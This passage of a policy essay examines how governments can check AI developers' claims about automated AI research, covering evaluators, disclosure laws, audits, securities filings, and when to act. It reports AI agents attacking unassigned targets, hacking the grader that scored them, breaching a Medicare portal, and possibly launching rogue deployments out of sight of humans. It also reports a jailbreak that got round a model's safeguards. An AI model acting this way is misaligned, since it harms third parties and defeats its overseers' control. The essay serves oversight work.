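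People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Banning such moves would leave evaluators with few people who know how to get the best performance from a frontier model, and testers without that skill will underestimate the model. But someone who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it now. Evaluators could require staff to disclose past employers and any shares they still hold, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year, and make them wait before joining a company whose models they have tested.

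## Obtaining what companies have not published

Even an independent evaluator can study only what a developer lets outsiders see. The best evidence on whether AI is about to take over AI research is inside the companies: unreleased models, the work those models already do there, how fast they do it, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

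Information a company omits can change the conclusion. METR read a confidential version of Anthropic's report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

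Anthropic's February report counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's finding of very low risk on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the finding because of other evidence, including its own tests.

### Asking on the record

A government can begin by asking companies questions. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency or in a congressional investigation risks up to five years in prison, and a witness under oath also risks a perjury charge. These laws deter lies about facts much better than they deter insincere opinions. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated but never charged them with perjury, which would have required proving what each man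 believed.

Officials will learn more by asking AI executives what has already happened than by asking when an automated AI researcher will arrive. They can ask whether any model has finished a month-long research project without human ideas, and on what date, how many staff use an unreleased model, and what share of the company's computing power AI agents used last quarter. Executives can still reply that they don't know, so officials should send the company the questions in writing a few weeks before the hearing.

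Officials can use a standard form to ask every developer the same questions at regular intervals, then compare companies and notice changes. Chan and colleagues think the information best suited to confidential reporting is AI's role in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and how much they spend on computing relative to labour. Answers are hard to compare when the form's terms are loosely defined, since one company may count an agent's debugging as "research" and another may not.

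Reporting requirements that depend on an executive order can disappear when a president revokes it. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order that called for the rule in January 2025, before the department had finished it. A statute would have been harder to repeal.

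### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows it. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties.

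| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Internal deployment | Yes. Large developers send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, in much the same way | Partly. A model that never reaches the European market probably falls outside |
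| Automated research | Only if the company sees a catastrophic risk in it | The same | The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk, and asks how a model has helped to develop others |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

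Of these laws, California's comes closest to giving officials the evidence behind a timeline claim. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But each company assesses the risk and writes the summary itself, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so officials elsewhere can't read them. The law also limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company that found its research going twice as fast, and judged this to be safe, would arguably have nothing to report.

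California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A reasonable, sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong therefore does not violate it. The European Commission can probe more directly by demanding information from a developer, and it can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

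The penalties differ greatly in size. The valuation that Senator Moreno cited in October implies that Anthropic's revenue was roughly $47 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in enough to cover California's $1 million penalty in about 11 minutes, while a penalty of 3% of its revenue would be about $1.4 billion.

Incident reports are useful because they describe something that has already happened, but what gets reported depends on how an incident is defined. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work, though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Most of California's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives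 its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether these agents did that. A government that wants early warning should also require reports of near misses.

### Employees who come forward

Staff can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It leaves out the engineers who train the next model, who may know more about the pace of research.

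In Europe, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law covers timeline claims well, because fast research isn't illegal. An employee who knows that the company has privately concluded that its next model needs almost no human help may have no breach to report, and might have to resign to speak freely, as Jacob Coxon did. Legislators could close this gap by protecting anyone who tells a named government office that the company has misled that office about research progress.

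A single employee sees only part of a company and may be mistaken or resentful, so officials should use what the employee tells them to decide which documents to request.

### Audits

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's records and controls against a standard. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

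The accord leaves open who may carry out an assessment and what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Developers could keep the promise with anything from a thorough audit to a narrow one by the firm that designed their controls. She runs a company that sells such audits, so clearer standards could bring her business, but anyone can check her point against the accord's text. She suggests that auditors disclose their commercial ties before starting and state in the report what they left out.

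An auditor needs more than a company's published documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied for an earlier review: five passages cut from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material is enough to find a careless argument, but a company could still withhold a document the reviewer doesn't know exists.

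### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the company's decisions about how to use it, and talk to staff. Amodei promised in September to admit such evaluators to Anthropic. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to do embedded evaluations itself.

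METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how fast they were improving and how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make the deployment very hard to stop. METR could not have established this by testing only public models.

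The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the pilot before publication without this being made public, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that it considered its need for good relations with companies when choosing which redactions to contest, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

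METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn went deeper. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducting about fifteen staff interviews and studying internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. Few findings could matter more for recursive self-improvement (RSI), but because of the redactions, outsiders must take this one largely on trust.

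Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave METR in June, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

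Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer without a law that gives evaluators the right to enter a company and report to the government, whether or not the company consents.

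Legal authority to demand information isn't always enough to obtain it. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012 even though government examiners worked inside the bank. In 2013, a US Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important data about the trades from its standard reports to the regulator. Evaluators inside an AI company should therefore draw some data directly from its systems instead of relying on reports that managers prepare.

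Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic thinks that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a debatable choice by that standard, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, or agreement on who should pay them.

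### What companies tell investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and officials anywhere can now read what it must tell investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay unless they show that they took reasonable care.

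An essay by the chief executive carries less legal risk, but once a company is listed, investors can sue over any public statement that misleads the market. They must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. A 1995 law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public. Forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus therefore have less protection than those in its later quarterly reports.

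Two Supreme Court decisions bear on claims about the future. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion saw a 5% chance of losing half its value because a government stopped it from training models. The expected loss would be $50 billion, which investors would want to know about. In *Omnicare* (2015), the court held that even a statement of opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company doesn't hold the opinion or makes it misleading by leaving out facts.

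These rules make some parts of a prospectus much better evidence than others. Lawyers advise companies to list every danger they can think of, because investors sue over missing warnings but rarely over unnecessary ones. A company therefore risks almost nothing by warning that AI might improve itself uncontrollably. Officials should give more weight to a statement that AI already does a specific share of the company's research, or will cut the company's costs by a specific date, because such a statement is riskier to make.

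Securities law protects investors, so companies may never disclose a danger to the public that wouldn't affect their share price. They also have no general duty under it to disclose how fast their research is going. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, files the same kinds of report, but it is so large that developments in one division may not count as material. Developers that have not sold shares to the public don't file a prospectus.

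Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report fraud on shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had misled investors about its research would now have legal protection and a financial reason to report it.

### Comparing one company's statements

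An official can learn a good deal by comparing a company's statements with each other. The passages below are all about how soon Anthropic expects dangerous or self-improving AI.

| Document, 2026 | Passage | Main risk to the company if it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal: Amodei's June essay, published with a draft law | "Serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind" | Lost credibility with legislators |
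| Risk report, August, public version | AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | A fine in California, or contradiction by an evaluator |
| Risk report, August, confidential version | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" | Contradiction by an evaluator |
| Public forecast: Amodei's September essay | In 6–12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" | Lost credibility with the public |
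| Prospectus, autumn | US government action is a risk to the business | Lawsuits by investors, without proof of intent |

Brinsa quotes both versions of the risk report. In a September essay, Amodei also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. That is compatible with the August report, since a speed-up of, say, 1.9 times would be drastic but still below two. But someone who read only the report would probably have worried less than someone who read only the essay, and it was the essay that asked governments to act.

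The official can test the September forecast by checking whether the prospectus lists the same danger, with a similar date. Amodei put the possible damage from such a swarm at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic began selling shares to the public about two months later. If the danger is missing, the company should explain why it did not tell investors about something urgent enough for an appeal to governments. If the danger is listed, that adds only a little weight to the forecast, because a company risks little by including a warning.

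The official should then check whether the company's business plans reflect the forecast. A company that expects AI to do most of its research by 2028 would presumably hire and buy computing power differently from one that doesn't. The official can also compare later filings with earlier ones, because a warning that changes from "could" to "has begun to" between two quarterly reports is more informative than either version alone.

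### What the companies propose

OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly. It plans to keep publishing figures even without one, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published later in September, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols across countries.

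In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Nolan reports that the assessments would cover internal training runs. They would therefore cover models that a company never releases, which pre-release tests would miss.

OpenAI's proposal would regularly give the public a figure, but OpenAI would still calculate it. Under Amodei's proposal, outsiders would be close to the evidence but might have to keep most of it secret. A legislature could combine the two by defining a few measures of research speed in law, requiring companies to publish the results, and having embedded evaluators check them. The evaluators could confirm the results without revealing how the company achieved them.

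### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Developers have a serious argument for secrecy: details of how one company sped up its research could help the others do the same, which a government that fears a race should not want. But the government can receive information that the public doesn't. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full text for five years. Officials can also publish industry totals, although a total for only four or five companies may let each of them infer a lot about its rivals.

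Secrets held by a government can also leak or be stolen. An office with files on every developer's training methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies. It could reduce the danger by collecting results instead of methods, since officials judging a timeline claim need to know how much faster research is going, but only occasionally which technique sped it up. Its staff could also read the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies.

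Smaller firms may find audits too expensive. Desai warns that this would leave gaps in the market, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Revenue thresholds such as California's spare most small companies, but they could also spare a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its best model only for research. A threshold based on computing power would cover that laboratory, so a government worried about RSI should apply the rules to any company that meets either threshold.

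The hardest objection is that the industry has helped to write these rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass the laws in California and New York, and SB 53 holds each large developer to a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A company can make its framework so vague that it is almost impossible to break. Legislators need the companies' technical advice, but they can write the definitions themselves and set a minimum content for every framework. They can also keep developers from choosing who inspects them. Amodei's June proposal would allow private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. The government could go further by paying the evaluators from a levy on developers and deciding which evaluator inspects which company.

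## The costs of reacting too much and too little

Even an official who has tested the models, questioned the company and read its confidential figures won't know for certain whether AI is about to take over AI research. The government still has to decide what to do, and reacting too much or too little can do serious harm.

### Racing and restricting

A government that believes a developer too readily can overreact in two opposite ways. It may try to win the race to build powerful AI by subsidising data centres, waiving the safety and environmental rules that slow them down, or starting a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Or it may hold the technology back with licences, bans, or rules so expensive to follow that only companies already at the frontier can afford to comply.

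The same forecast can lead governments to react too much or too little. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Kannegieter replied that leaders who believed this could justify almost anything, from nationalising laboratories to banning some large models. He compared the belief to the domino theory, the Cold War idea that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours, which helped to bring the United States into the Vietnam War. Advances in AI have since made much of his technical case outdated, but this argument doesn't depend on it. A desperate measure that makes sense if AGI is three years away may be pointless if there are ten years to do safety research and build trust between countries.

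Restriction also harms people, but they are easy to overlook because their loss is a benefit they never receive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

### Preparation that takes years

A government that reacts too little loses time, though it may notice nothing wrong at first, and some preparations take many years. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked researchers for encryption methods that a quantum computer could not break. It published the first final standards in 2024, and the government aimed to move its own systems to such methods by 2035. Nobody knew when a powerful enough quantum computer would exist, but officials could see that the work would take nearly two decades.

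Suppose a government needs three years to recruit and equip a team that can test frontier models. If an automated AI researcher arrives in March 2028, the government should have started by March 2025. If it arrives in 2036, the government can wait until 2033. So officials should ask how long each preparation takes before they argue about when very powerful AI will arrive.

International agreements may take the longest. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind nuclear arms treaties. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos.

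### How sure a government needs to be

Officials can compare the two errors with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the loss that a measure would avert if the claim is true (after subtracting what the measure costs), and C the cost of taking the measure needlessly. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so a government should act when:

> pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

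B and C can be in any unit, such as billions of dollars, as long as both use the same one. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Measure | B | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a government team to test frontier models | 100 | 5 | About 5% |
| Require confidential reports on the pace of research | 20 | 1 | About 5% |
| Require a licence for every new frontier model | 100 | 80 | About 44% |
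| Run a public information campaign | 2 | 1 | About 33% |

Suppose one minister thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, a second thinks 30% and a third 60%. On these numbers, all three should vote to train the testers and require the reports, but only the third should vote for licences. Governments can therefore agree on cheap measures that would help a great deal without agreeing on when very powerful AI will arrive.

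A low cost isn't enough to justify a measure, however. The information campaign costs no more than the reports, but it would avert so little harm that two of the three ministers should reject it.

The calculation also shows that a developer's announcement may matter little to a decision. If an interested developer's claim raises an official's estimate from 20% to 25%, as in the earlier example, none of the four decisions changes. An official deciding whether to license models should look for evidence that could raise the estimate above 44%, or reconsider whether licences would cost as much as 80.

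People who seem to disagree about how likely a forecast is to be right may actually disagree about how much a response would help if it is. A supporter of a crash programme may think it would save the country from a rival that builds very powerful AI first. Someone who fears losing control of AI may think the same programme would make the disaster worse if the forecast is right, so they would not consider it justified however likely the forecast is.

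### Where the calculation strains

Nobody knows p for claims about AI taking over AI research. An official who considers anything from 10% to 60% reasonable can approve the first two measures, because they pass at every value in that range. The calculation can't settle whether to require licences. Some decision theorists would ignore probabilities here and choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. In the licensing example, a government could lose 100 by failing to act and 80 by acting needlessly, so it would act. This rule is a poor way to respond to frightening claims, because the government would act even if the chance were one in a thousand.

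Irreversible harm causes a similar problem. If a disaster would be 100 times worse than in the licensing example, so that B is 10,000, the threshold falls from 44% to less than 1%. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss could justify any measure on the smallest suspicion. Officials should include irreversible harm, both from acting and from failing to act. A government that took emergency control of AI might never give it back, and an attempt to stop a rival's programme by force could start a war.

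The calculation also assumes that the government must decide now. Suppose it thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Licensing immediately would gain 10 on average (half of 100, minus half of 80). If waiting a year would reveal whether the claim is true, and licences would still avert a loss of 70 by then, waiting would gain 35 on average. The gain is larger because the government would require licences only if it needed them. For training testers, acting now gains 47.5, so the government shouldn't wait. In practice, a year rarely settles such a question completely, and waiting is worth less if the evidence will remain unclear or if AI could advance very quickly in the meantime.

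Finally, some measures change the chance that dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that chance is 20% by 2030 and the AI would do 100 units of damage. A crash programme might halve the damage by keeping the technology in careful hands, but also raise the chance of arrival to 35%. The expected damage would then fall only from 20 units to 17.5, before counting the programme's cost.

A warning can also look foolish because the measures taken in response prevented the harm. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the "millennium bug", a fault that could have made computers misread the year 2000. Very little went wrong. People who had repaired systems thought this proved the work was worthwhile. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few problems. Officials judged on results will face the same argument about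 AI.

### False alarms and missed warnings

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The US Air Force, which stood to get more missiles and bombers if the Soviet force was large, produced some of the highest estimates. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought the Soviet Union had only a few. By September, satellite photographs had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the true number at four.

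John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that he said favoured the Soviet Union. His administration soon learned that the United States was ahead, but still settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary since Kennedy took office, said that the country had more warheads than it had planned or needed, because it had built them to guard against a Soviet build-up that it could not rule out. Satellite photographs were a far better response to the uncertainty than more missiles, and they worked because they didn't depend on the opinions of any of the armed services. But officials who had simply discounted the Air Force's claim of a Soviet lead would have been right only by luck, since the Soviet Union did have the technology and later built long-range missiles in large numbers.

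In the 1976 swine flu programme, officials believed sincere experts. A virus thought to resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, so the government took over the liability. About 45 million people had the vaccine that autumn, but no pandemic came. The vaccine caused roughly 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and occasionally kill, and the government stopped the programme in December.

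Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reported that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. Even 2% was probably enough to justify making the vaccine. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. A 2% chance of a pandemic only a tenth as deadly would have meant 1,350 deaths on average, so a fully effective programme would have cost about $100,000 per death averted.

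Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have manufactured the vaccine and then waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. Supporters of immediate vaccination reasonably replied that flu could cross the country faster than doctors could vaccinate people. A government that expects AI to advance gradually can prepare a measure and wait to use it, whereas one that expects a sudden jump has less time to wait.

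Reacting too little to warnings has often done more harm than reacting too much. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collected 14 cases of missed warnings, including asbestos. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999. The report projected that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years.

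Critics complained that the agency had looked only for warnings that governments should have heeded. For a second volume in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. These were the swine flu programme and alarms about saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. They classed the rest as real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, and other kinds of dispute.

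The study does not show that fewer than 5% of alarms are false, because Hansen and Tickner took their cases mainly from the writings of people who thought regulators worried too much, and the resulting list covers famous disputes but omits forgotten alarms. They also did not count an alarm as false while scientists still disagreed about it, and some of those alarms may still prove false. Nearly all the alarms concerned health or the environment, where overreaction usually means a needless restriction, so the study offers little evidence about races, such as the one over missiles.

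### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

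The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, without any details of the threat.

David Sacks made the administration's case publicly, saying that officials had acted reluctantly after Dario Amodei refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed senior official called the order "a last resort", according to a second-hand quotation in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*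 (2026). Officials were also worried about China, which might have used the model or copied it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It still wanted Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

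More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued that defenders were losing some of their best tools while Chinese models were only months behind, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

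By then Anthropic had tried the Amazon researchers' requests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

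If those results are right, the order did very little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, who could have used another model. The government could have run the same comparison before acting, probably in hours or days. But nearly all the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. Officials also had some reason for alarm, because the company itself had described Mythos models as exceptionally good at hacking. They couldn't know on 12 June whether someone would soon extend a narrow jailbreak into a broad one. Their strongest argument is that the order was easy to reverse, and they reversed it within three weeks.

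The way the government acted is harder to defend. The order followed no published threshold, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not disclosed the order's text. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime and points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models.

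*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, takes a more mixed view. The centre accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Adam Conner wrote both this paper and the October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, so the two shouldn't count as separate opinions.

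### Congress after the September warnings

Congress faced almost the opposite problem in September, when Jacob Coxon and several of his former colleagues warned that AI could kill everyone. Dozens of members called for urgent action, Solender reported. Two House members proposed that developers build in a "kill switch" to turn off AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

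The leaders of the majority disagreed. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports House speaker Mike Johnson's warning that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some Democrats were sceptical too. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who came with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

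The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the elections on 3 November, and no AI safety bill was close to becoming law. Johnson did plan a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. The Congress that begins in January 2027 will have about 14 months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

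Johnson was probably right that a law on superintelligence written in four days would have been bad. A pause would be among the most expensive measures Congress could take, so members who doubted Coxon's forecast had good reason to oppose it. But other proposals would have cost very little. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing on AI testing and cyberattacks, and other members wanted a select committee on AI. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported the committee, because it could study AI in depth and spare their own staff the work. Members could therefore have set up the committee without deciding whether Coxon's forecast for the end of the decade was right.

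### Australia's three months

A government can also react too little because nobody tells it what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules.

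The breach of the government's system did little damage, so it would be weak grounds for an expensive measure such as banning AI agents. But officials lost three months in which they could have looked for similar breaches. If they had assessed in July whether AI agents were becoming dangerous, they would not have known about an attack on their own system. A duty to report such breaches within a few days would cost companies little and would be useful even if every forecast about automated research proved wrong.

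### The main positions

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken before the evidence is strong may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave society unprepared or unable to reduce the danger. The report doesn't recommend either choice, but it describes some ways to ease the dilemma, such as early warning systems and requirements that developers show evidence of safety before a release.

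Critics of regulation could object that every new technology poses an evidence dilemma, and that governments usually do best to wait. Bengio and his colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that recent progress has been so fast that a careful study can be out of date before it is published. But detailed rules go out of date just as fast, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI will change society a great deal, but people and organisations will determine how quickly. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want governments to rely on controlling the models. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

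This view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and argue that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be normal in this sense.

Their case for resilience fits the calculation well. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a superintelligence, an ordinary criminal with an AI agent, or a criminal without one, so money spent on resilience is rarely wasted. Their case for slow change is weaker for AI research itself, because a developer can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for regulators or customers. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are testing it. In their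 first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers produced by AI agents. These results are good evidence about the agents tested, but like other disappointing results, they may not hold for the next models.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree to halt AI development and enforce the agreement. If they are right about the danger, halting would be worth even an enormous economic cost. Even a sceptic who gives them only a 5% chance of being right can't dismiss the argument, because the loss would be permanent.

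The hardest question about a halt is what it would achieve. If one country stops and the others continue, it bears most of the burden and averts little of the danger. Goldstein, who thinks Anthropic was right to raise the alarm, says that any pause would need China's cooperation, which he considers unlikely, and physical checks on the supply of AI chips. Some of his evidence calls for caution, though. He writes that Anthropic warned of a breakthrough "perhaps two years away", but the company gave no date. A government that feels pressed to choose between a halt and a race should check such details in the original source.

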